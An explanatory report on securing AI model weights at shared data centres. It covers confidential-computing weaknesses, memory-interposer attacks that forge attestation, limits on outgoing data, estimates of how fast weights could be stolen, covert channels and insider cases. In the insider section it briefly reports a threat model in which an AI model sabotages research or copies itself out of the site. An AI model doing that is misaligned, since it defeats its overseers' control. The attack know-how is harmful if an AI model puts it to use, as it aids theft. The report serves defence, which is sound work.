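The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Confidential computing removes the host's operating system, hypervisor, management controller and administrators from this base, but the base for a GPU server is still large.

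| Trusted part | Who supplies it | What an attacker gains by compromising it |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor, its firmware and memory encryption | Intel or AMD | The virtual machine's contents, including its keys for talking to the GPU |
| Operating system and GPU driver in the virtual machine | Tenant and NVIDIA | The same |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | The weights in GPU memory |
| Certificates and reference values | Intel, AMD and NVIDIA | Approval for a false or altered machine |
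| Key broker and its rules | Model owner | The model's decryption key |
| The program that runs the model | Tenant or model owner | Whatever the program can read |

NVIDIA's GPU protection requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and it has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. A developer who relies on NVIDIA's protection therefore also relies on Intel's or AMD's.

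### The case for sharing with hostile tenants

The argument that hostile tenants can safely share hardware has four premises:

- Nobody can read the memory outside the chip.
- The attestation report is truthful.
- Nobody can take the signing keys.
- The attacker has no physical access to the machine.

If all four premises hold, an attacker who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data and can't trick the key broker. But the premises aren't independent, because an attacker who can reach the memory modules can undermine the other three.

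### Reading encrypted memory

Memory encryption in today's servers is deterministic. If the processor writes the value P to address a using key k, the memory module stores

C = E_k(a, P),

so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches the connection between the processor and the memory can't decrypt C directly, but he can notice when it repeats. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, he only has to learn which of two patterns means which.

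Two groups exploited this design in attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM, published around October 2025. Both placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module using DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) puts the equipment cost at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. WireTap only observed memory traffic, while Battering RAM also redirected memory accesses, which let the attackers read and change data that SGX, Intel's older protection for parts of programs, was supposed to isolate. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly affects confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly affects integrity.

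Later that month, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron; earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and TDX. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor.

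The device could watch only one of the Intel server's 16 or more memory channels. The researchers therefore also had to control the host's operating system to make the secret data pass through that channel at a known moment. A contractor who can open a server but can't change its software would need an accomplice who can.

Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will always have the weakness.

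Copying a large model by recognising repeated values in encrypted memory is difficult. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to catalogue. However, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Stealing a cryptographic key is usually more efficient, because the key is short and gives access to everything else.

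Data also leaves the chip through its links to other chips. Gu and colleagues intercepted the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. The contents of commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not, so a hostile host could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time that large transfers took also revealed something about their size. The firewall did better, as only 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million locations they probed in the GPU's control registers returned anything other than zero or an error. NVIDIA hasn't explained what those 1,042 locations are for. They tested only one GPU at a time and couldn't assess NVIDIA's main programming software because it is closed-source.

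Some multi-GPU servers use a weaker mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but suggests that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to get. The difficulty of getting this equipment may deter a contractor, but it probably wouldn't deter a state.

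### Stealing the keys and forging the report

Chuang and colleagues used their device to steal the key that Intel's attestation depends on. The program that signs with this key reads it a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each group of bits. They could recognise the entries by their encrypted form, so the order of the lookups revealed the key. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals 4 bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit key. The machine they extracted the key from had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date.

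With that key, they could sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. A thief could buy a suitable server and extract its key without going near the developer's building. If he also had a copy of the encrypted weights, he could send the key broker a forged report and receive the decryption key.

A valid signature is good evidence only if no attacker has had physical access to any machine whose reports the broker accepts. The developer has a reasonable chance of meeting this condition if the broker accepts reports only from 50 servers in the developer's own hall, but no realistic chance if it accepts them from every genuine Intel server in the world.

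The attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers don't claim to have extracted any NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, together with a forged Intel report for the main processor. They could then run GPU jobs without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. A GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU in the right state exists somewhere. The system relied on the Intel report to link that GPU to the computer asking for the key, so a forged Intel report could falsely link the two.

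Attestation reports can also mislead without any physical attack. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD had used an insecure hash to check updates to its processors' internal code, which allowed an attacker to load a malicious update. The same blog describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection using software alone. A report made at start-up wouldn't reveal later tampering with the program. Companies can usually fix such flaws with firmware updates, so the checker should reject processors without them.

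Even an accurate attestation report only identifies the code. Someone still has to read that code and decide whether giving it the weights is safe.

### When physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute that these attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel had already declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, although it recommends an integrity mode on newer processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM.

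This design is defensible, since every product has limits and Intel stated this one in 2021. But Chuang and colleagues point out that server protections rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many customers buy these protections to avoid having to trust the operator.

Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and its memory. The model excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package. However, the whole system is only as strong as the main processor's protection, and Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the wires leading to the memory modules. A customer who reads the GPU threat model might therefore wrongly think that these modules are safe.

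What confidential computing is worth therefore depends on the neighbour.

| Neighbour | What it controls | How well the protection holds |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tenant on the same server | Its own programs | Well, apart from timing leaks and undiscovered flaws |
| Attacker on the management network | The host's software | Fairly well, if the broker checks every report |
| Contractor who can open the rack | The hardware, briefly | Less well, and poorly if he has help from someone who controls the software |
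| Operator who owns and runs the servers | Hardware and software | Poorly against published attacks |

Timing leaks remain because encryption hides the contents of memory but doesn't prevent two tenants from competing for access to it. Attacks that measure contention on a shared memory controller could therefore still work.

### Making the hardware harder to attack

A customer can reduce the risk without new chips by restricting which machines may receive the key. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting lists of approved processors, or ways of verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre. Intel says that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Such a list prevents a thief from using his own server, but somebody still has to guard the listed servers.

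The obvious next step is to lock the racks and fit them with alarms. To install an interposer, someone has to shut down the server, open it and remove a memory module. One more shutdown attracts little attention in a cluster where parts fail every day. The alarm should therefore block the release of keys to that server until a trusted technician has looked inside, because a log entry might go unread.

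Tamper-responsive packages erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. Banks have long used small sealed computers of this kind to protect their keys, and a developer can use one for its key broker. Sealing a whole GPU server would be harder because it needs a lot of cooling and frequent repairs. A false alarm does limited harm if the package erases only a temporary key, because the server then loses just its current work and has to pass attestation again.

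GPUs already have some natural resistance because their memory is inside the package, with no socket where an attacker could insert a board. Gu and colleagues consider probing that memory difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip. This suggests a better design, in which the accelerator controls its own isolation and receives the model's key directly, without exposing the weights to the main processor. The main processor's memory modules would then never hold the unencrypted weights or their key. The main processor would still handle users' questions and the model's answers, unless users encrypted those for the accelerator too. Researchers have worked towards this design since at least 2018, when the Graviton project proposed changing the GPU's command processor. The project could only emulate its design because NVIDIA's hardware is closed.

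NVIDIA says its Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack, covering the main processors, the GPUs and the links between them. This would suit a model too large for one server and help meet the SL5 draft's requirement that accelerators encrypt what they send each other. There appears to be no public independent test of these claims. Judging by the published attacks, such a test should first examine whether the main processor's memory encryption is deterministic and whether a GPU's attestation report is securely tied to the rack it is in. Until someone has run such a test, a developer should not treat a Rubin rack as safe from a hostile landlord.

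### What the protection costs

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of low overhead, but they also report some high overheads.

| Job | Lost speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
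| One GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable cost comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection, so the extra time for each step in generating text is roughly

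number of instructions × 12 microseconds.

One common program sends about 185 instructions per step, which adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. The standard software in the table normally copies each new token to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but with protection on, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish.

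Confidential computing slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange corrections, and encrypting NVLink reduces training speed by about a tenth or more. If the same loss applied to a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the developer would need roughly 1,100 to 1,500 more to make up for it. The figure could be higher, since Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. The calculations inside each GPU run at nearly full speed, so reducing communication would reduce the slowdown.

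Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. Their server used a Xeon 6 processor, from one of the lines Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. For the modest slowdown shown in the table, confidential computing therefore gives good protection against remote attackers, but much less against somebody who can fit an interposer.

### Which servers in the leased halls need it

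The developer in the invented example has to worry about the landlord's contractors and anyone who breaks into its management network, but not about a cloud operator, because it owns its servers and runs their software. Confidential computing is worth its small overhead on the servers that run finished models, including any that the outside evaluator uses. It is harder to justify for the whole training cluster, where the overhead is higher and the neighbours have no accounts.

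The key broker should be outside the building, preferably in the developer's home country, so that nobody can take the encrypted disks and the key in one visit. It should accept reports only from processors on a list of those the developer owns. If a contractor carries off a complete server, the developer can remove its processors from the list, and the server won't receive the key again.

Repairs are the weak point, because a contractor replacing a faulty memory module is working where an interposer would go. The developer's own staff should make these repairs on the protected servers. Refurbished processors are also a risk, since a previous owner may have extracted the signing key, and the processor's attestation reports would still look normal. For these few servers, the developer should buy new processors from a source it trusts and keep them locked up from the day they arrive.

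## Air gaps and limits on outgoing data

Separate networks and confidential computing help keep attackers away from the weights. An attacker who reaches the weights still has to get a terabyte of data out of the site. The developer can make that very slow, mainly with air gaps, data diodes and caps on outgoing bandwidth.

### What each barrier lets through

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a protected system and outside networks. It prevents remote attackers from logging in and compromised machines from sending data out over the internet. But *DiskFiltration* (2016), a study of one way around air gaps, cites several published break-ins and says attackers can get in through malicious insiders, stolen passwords or physical access.

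A data diode physically lets data pass in only one direction. A simple version has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with nothing that could send light back. If the diode points into the site, staff can import data and no secrets can leave through it, but malicious software can still come in. If it points outwards, the site can send out its logs without letting outsiders send commands in through it, but a thief inside can send secrets out too.

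Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose a terminal that runs its own AI model and receives outside data only through a one-way broadcast or a data diode. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design, so they have a commercial interest in it. The terminal suits someone who only needs to read the model's answers there, but most sites also have to send data out.

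An outgoing-bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave. If the cap is B bits per second, then at most

B × t bits

can leave through that link in t seconds, whatever the thief does to encrypt or disguise them. The cap should be in separate hardware, because an attacker who controls the servers could remove a limit set in their software. It also has to cover every link, since five links with a cap of 1 megabit per second each can carry 5 megabits per second between them. A cap doesn't stop anything small.

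### When is a site really disconnected?

An air gap is defined only by the absence of network connections, so a site can have one while people carry large amounts of data in and out by hand. Sending out a one-terabyte portable drive every day averages 93 megabits per second, which is 93 times the capacity of a 1-megabit-per-second connection. Drives can also bring malicious software in. Most researchers think that Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, got in on a USB drive.

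Software updates cause a similar problem. Without them, a site keeps its known flaws, but installing them means trusting the suppliers. A data diode can bring updates in without opening a path out. Staff can also test each update on a separate machine and check its signature, which shows who issued the update but not whether it is harmless.

The term "air gap" fits least well when encrypted links join two disconnected sites. The SL5 draft describes its whole network as air-gapped, although the network may join several data centres and remote offices over encrypted links. If those links use a carrier's cables, the isolation depends on the encryptors at each end. If somebody connects one of the offices to the internet, every site on the network loses its air gap. "A single isolated network" would be a more accurate description.

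The label "air-gapped" is not very informative. A developer can describe a site better by listing everything that crosses its boundary, along with the direction, the amount per day and who approves it.

### How long a theft takes

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The model in the leased halls takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

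at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes a thousand times as long, about 93 days. The table adds a slower link, and a copy of the weights that a thief has compressed from 8 bits per parameter to 1.

| Outgoing speed | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Compressed weights (125 gigabytes) | Algorithmic insight (1 megabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | Under a hundredth of a second |
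| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 8 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 3 years | 13 minutes |

### The argument from size

A model's weights are far larger than the text it sends to its users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits Greenblatt (2024) with the idea of using this difference for security. The developer caps outgoing data just high enough for legitimate answers, so stealing the weights would take prohibitively long. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the AI company Anthropic already limits outgoing data for this reason.

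The argument assumes that a thief needs nearly all the weights at nearly full size, that somebody will notice him before he finishes, and that he has no easier way to get an equivalent model. All three assumptions are open to challenge.

**Compression.** Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can compress a model much harder and repair the damage later with more training. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, the model scored 54.9 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

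A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 percent to 65.5 percent at 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits, although the researchers used much less data to repair it. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't fully test the resulting model.

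Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. A developer should still plan for a thief needing only 1 bit per parameter, which would cut the time to steal the model at 1 megabit per second from 93 days to 12. If a tenth of a bit were enough, the theft would take 28 hours.

**Slow leakage.** A patient thief can hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that he controls. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

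T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

In one example, a thief tries to steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each. He has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that text to carry the weights. Without compression, he needs 6,000 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, he has about a 0.25 percent chance of finishing. If he compresses the weights 32-fold, he needs 188 days and his chance rises to 83 percent. If each account also receives one image a day, he needs less than four days.

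These assumptions favour the thief, since 200,000 fake accounts are a lot to hide and the 32-fold compression would damage the model. The formula also ignores that a busier thief may be easier to catch. Still, the result depends heavily on detection. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing in 188 days would fall from 83 percent to 15 percent.

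A cap therefore slows a theft, and the developer has to use the extra time to look for the thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends letting a message leave the server only in reply to a request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data unprompted. Brown and colleagues tested a mark, hidden in the weights, that records when and where a copy was in use. The mark survived further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. The mark would help the developer trace a stolen copy but wouldn't prevent the theft.

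**Partial theft.** Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The exception is an adapted public model, because a thief needs only the weights added to it. If those make up a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model, they take up 1 gigabyte at one byte per weight, and a thief could send them out in 2.2 hours at 1 megabit per second.

**Imitation.** A rival can also copy a model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. A cap on outgoing data is a poor defence because text takes little space. A billion tokens of answers is about 4 gigabytes, which takes nine hours to send at 1 megabit per second. Brown and colleagues say that models made this way usually perform significantly worse than the original.

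A recent experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems that very little data is enough to pass on a large model's abilities. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku asked the company's large model Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 percent, depending on the test, of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus could solve. Most of this improvement came from letting Haiku try again, because it did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The ten bits from Opus changed the result by only −4 to +9 percentage points. The experiment also passed on help with one problem at a time, which is much less than copying a model.

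Despite these challenges, the argument from size holds fairly well for sites that send out little data. It does not hold for imitation, which the developer has to limit by controlling who can query the model and how much.

### How low can the cap be?

Suppose that the outside evaluator in the leased halls runs 100 test conversations at once, and that the model writes 50 tokens per second in each. At about 32 bits per token, the answers need

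100 × 50 × 32 = 160,000 bits per second.

Under that cap, a thief who used the whole link would need 1.6 years to send out the full weights, or 72 days if they were compressed to 1 bit per parameter.

The developer can lower the cap by compressing the answers before they leave. Rinberg and colleagues explain that a language model can predict which words are likely and give them shorter codes, which reduces text to roughly a tenth of its size without changing it. The cap could then be 16,000 bits per second, and the theft would take 16 years, or two years at 1 bit per parameter. Asking the model for a shorter version of each answer reduces the text to about 3 percent of its original size, but this changes the wording, and an evaluator may need to see the original.

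Limiting outgoing data protects a busy public service much less well. A service that sends out a million tokens per second without compression needs 32 megabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the full weights in under three days. Images and video need far more bandwidth.

### The SL5 draft's network and weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses a cap on outgoing data as the last line of defence inside a network with no outside connections, where developers build, train and run their most valuable models. The network's Weight Enclaves contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including systems for training, answering questions and studying how a model works. Each enclave has to be in a single facility.

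Only software that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature can run in an enclave. An attacker may still be able to get data out by combining several approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

Data from outside must stay in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated checks and human review. The checks look for poisoned training data and for text written to manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is still inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

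Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit still works if every other control fails or nobody notices the attack. The draft doesn't say what the limit should be. To keep outgoing data small, the developer can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or send out only summaries of results. A powerful model inside the enclave could also write the plan for an experiment and send it to weaker models outside to carry out.

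The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, but they aren't by the definition above, because they exchange code and answers with the rest of the network. Their protection depends on strict control of that exchange and on the assumption that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say an enclave needs other controls if this assumption doesn't hold.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

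RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a site used only for inference, which means running models that are already trained, and protected at SL5. Because the site would do no training or research, it would need far less new software and have less reason to send out large files.

The design divides the site into strictly separate partitions. Data diodes control the direction of traffic between them, and formally verified protocols govern what can pass. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a proof can cover every possible message.

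In a design like this, a question can enter through one diode and the answer leave through another. Data flows both ways, as in an ordinary connection, but engineers can inspect and limit each direction separately. The protocol can reject anything that isn't a properly formed question or answer.

A proof like this applies to the hardware only if the hardware matches the design, and a properly formed answer may still contain hidden data. RAND tries to keep the hardware close to the design by using purpose-built parts with as few features as possible and applying formal methods to the most critical ones. A bandwidth cap would limit how much data a thief could hide in the answers.

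RAND says that developers could build such centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it thought SL5 was out of reach for anyone. The two judgments are compatible because the new design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Given these limits, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its claim still needs a practical test.

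### Why insights need a different framework

A cap that protects the weights barely protects algorithmic insights, which fit in much smaller files. The cap would have to be 1 bit per second for a 1-megabyte file to take as long to leave as the weights do at 1 megabit per second. At that speed, the model would need about half a minute to send a single token.

Many insights can be stolen without crossing the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework because insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers. They list 44 ways to steal an insight. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and careless disclosure by staff as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

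The study's five insight security levels add to RAND's levels for weights, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The two lowest levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and separate network segments. The top two require isolated, shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

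From the second level up, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the part of the secret they need. This leaves fewer computers for an attacker to search and fewer people who could reveal the whole method.

### Covert channels out of disconnected machines

Malicious software on a disconnected machine can still send data to a nearby receiver by changing the machine's radio emissions, lights, sound or heat. The software first has to get onto the machine, for example on a drive or in an update. *xLED* (2017) and *LED-it-GO* (2017) compare the speeds that researchers have achieved. The table gives some of their figures and the time it would take to send a page of notes or the one-terabyte model at each speed.

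| Signal | Speed | Range | Page of notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Up to 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | 125 days | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | About 15 metres | 27 hours | A million years |
| Radio from a graphics card or video cable | 480 bits per second | 5 to 10 metres | 50 seconds | 530 years |
| Radio from a USB connection | 4,800 bits per second | 5 to 10 metres | 5 seconds | 53 years |
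| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 6 seconds | 63 years |

More recent work hasn't changed the picture much. *RAMBO* (2024) used radio signals from a computer's memory and reached hundreds of bits per second.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, argues that tolerating low rates of leakage makes the defences far cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. Tolerating that rate is sensible for weights, but a 256-bit key would leak in a twentieth of a second.

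The speeds in the table are also for single machines or components. If 1,250 servers each leaked 4,000 bits per second through a light, and one camera could read them all, the total would be 5 megabits per second, enough to send out the weights in 19 days. This attack would require malicious software on every server, and there seems to be no published test of it. Covering the lights and keeping cameras out of the hall prevents it and costs very little.

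### What isolation costs

Isolation slows research down. On an ordinary network, a researcher can download a program and try it within minutes, but in a weight enclave the program must first pass tests and be signed. Researchers also have to study the model's internal workings inside the enclave, because the data may be too large to send out.

Remote work gets harder too. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The later SL5 draft lets engineers work from offices in cities such as San Francisco, but those offices must meet the same physical requirements as the data centres. Working from home on the protected network is effectively impossible.

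Air gaps and limits on outgoing data may make training across several sites infeasible. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes DiLoCo, a method in which groups of accelerators train separately and combine their results only once every hundred steps or so, which is about every 17 minutes if a step takes 10 seconds. Each exchange is about as large as the weights, so a cap low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also block the exchange. With the daily exchange by disk that the SL5 draft mentions, the sites would go 8,640 steps without combining their results, and it is uncertain how well a model would learn that way.

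Some people who want stronger security still think parts of this would be too expensive or slow companies down too much. In her talk, Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, which have to keep up with competitors. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its competitors do not, and that full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars. On this view, a developer that slows its own research to protect its lead may lose the lead anyway.

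As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is six months ahead and isolation slows its research by 20 percent. Over a year, it would lose 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation is worth it only if it lowers the chance of theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. If isolation slows research by only 5 percent, the threshold falls to 10 points. Nobody has published good measurements of how much isolation slows research or reduces the chance of theft at an AI company.

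The calculation covers only the developer's competitive position. Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromised model could do, so a government may reasonably want more isolation than a company would choose. He recommends developing the tools now, without necessarily using them all, and starting with small sites that only run finished models.

It seems right to cap the data that can leave systems holding finished weights before disconnecting a whole research network. A cap is easy to apply where little data has to leave, and most researchers would hardly notice it. Disconnecting the network is much harder to justify until the models are valuable enough to attract a state's best attackers.

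### A cap for the leased halls

The developer in the invented example can put both halls inside one boundary because they are in the same building. The accelerators can then exchange data at full speed, as long as the developer protects the cables between the halls.

Very little data has to leave the site during training. A cap of 10 kilobits per second allows about 100 megabytes a day, which is plenty for logs and graphs of the model's progress. Sending the full weights at that speed would take 25 years. Staff can bring in software and data through a data diode and take a finished model out on an encrypted disk. That disk can carry more in one trip than the capped link could in decades, so the developer needs strict rules about who handles it.

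The rival's affiliate is 5 metres above the nearest accelerators. The faster radio channels can reach that far, at least without a floor in between, and could carry a page of notes in seconds. The cluster needs only the code it runs, so the developer should keep research notes, explanations and records of failed experiments out of the building.

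## Staff, contractors and other insiders

An insider is a person or organisation that misuses authorised access, willingly or under pressure. Every barrier has to let through the people who work behind it, and a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a technician from carrying a checkpoint out on a disk or a researcher from remembering an insight.

### Kinds of insider

| Kind | How it comes about | Why it is hard to spot | What helps most |
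|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | A rival offers money, a job or a cause | He may have had a clean record when he was hired | Limits on what one person can take |
| Coerced | Somebody threatens him or his family, or a state orders him to help | He has no motive of his own to discover | A safe way to report threats, and quick help |
| Planted | A rival sends a candidate to apply for the job | He has a prepared history and behaves well | Checks with people who knew him, and slow access to secrets |
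| Careless | He talks too freely or props a door open | He means no harm, so he acts normally | Training, and fewer secrets to let slip |

Careless employees fit the definition of an insider threat only loosely, but their mistakes can be as damaging as theft. The kinds of insider also overlap, since a rival can use a careless employee's mistake to blackmail him. Some insiders start stealing without being recruited.

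Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the site as a separate form of insider threat. Their first draft has no controls designed specifically for it, though they expect the defences against states to address much of this threat too.

### Why a shared building blurs the line

Neighbours and insiders are usually different people in a company's own building, but at a shared site they may be the same. The landlord's technicians may hold keys to several tenants' halls, a hardware vendor's engineers may repair servers for all of the tenants, and short-term contractors do the remaining work. The developer didn't hire these people and may not know their names.

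A rival also gains more by recruiting a technician at a shared site, because one technician can open several tenants' doors. The recruitment is easier to hide as well, because a rival that is a tenant can meet the technician by reporting a broken pump, while a spy normally has to invent a reason to meet a target.

Even a small risk per person adds up. If each of *n* people with access has an independent chance *p* of turning hostile in a year, the chance that at least one does is

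1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person with access independently has a 0.1 percent chance of helping an attacker (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 20 employees will do so is about 2 percent. It rises to 18 percent if 180 contractors also have access. The most effective control may therefore be to let fewer people enter.

### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They contained know-how rather than model weights, so a tight cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the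 uploads.

Ding was meanwhile building a career in China. In November 2023, while still employed by Google, he pitched his own start-up on stage in Beijing, The Wire China (2026) reported. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office, since the door log recorded only the badge's location.

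According to the original indictment, Ding copied the contents of files into new documents before uploading them, and Google's leak-detection software missed it. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, questioned him, and accepted his signed assurance that he had deleted the material. It searched his full history only after learning of the Beijing pitch. That was about 19 months after the first upload, and he had already resigned.

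A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts. The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, developers should worry about what a more careful thief could do.

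### Escorts who couldn't judge the work

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, which runs cloud systems for the department, relies on engineers around the world, including in China. For nearly a decade, it used "digital escorts" to get around the requirement. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), an investigation for the American newsroom ProPublica, describes these escorts as Americans with security clearances who often lacked the skill to supervise the engineers. Some were former military personnel who had little coding experience and earned barely more than the minimum wage.

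An engineer abroad would briefly describe a task, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system. A former Microsoft engineer told ProPublica that escorts would not know if a program with a harmless name did something malicious. Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access and that it trained the escorts. A former vice president who helped develop the scheme said that logs and other safeguards left minimal risk.

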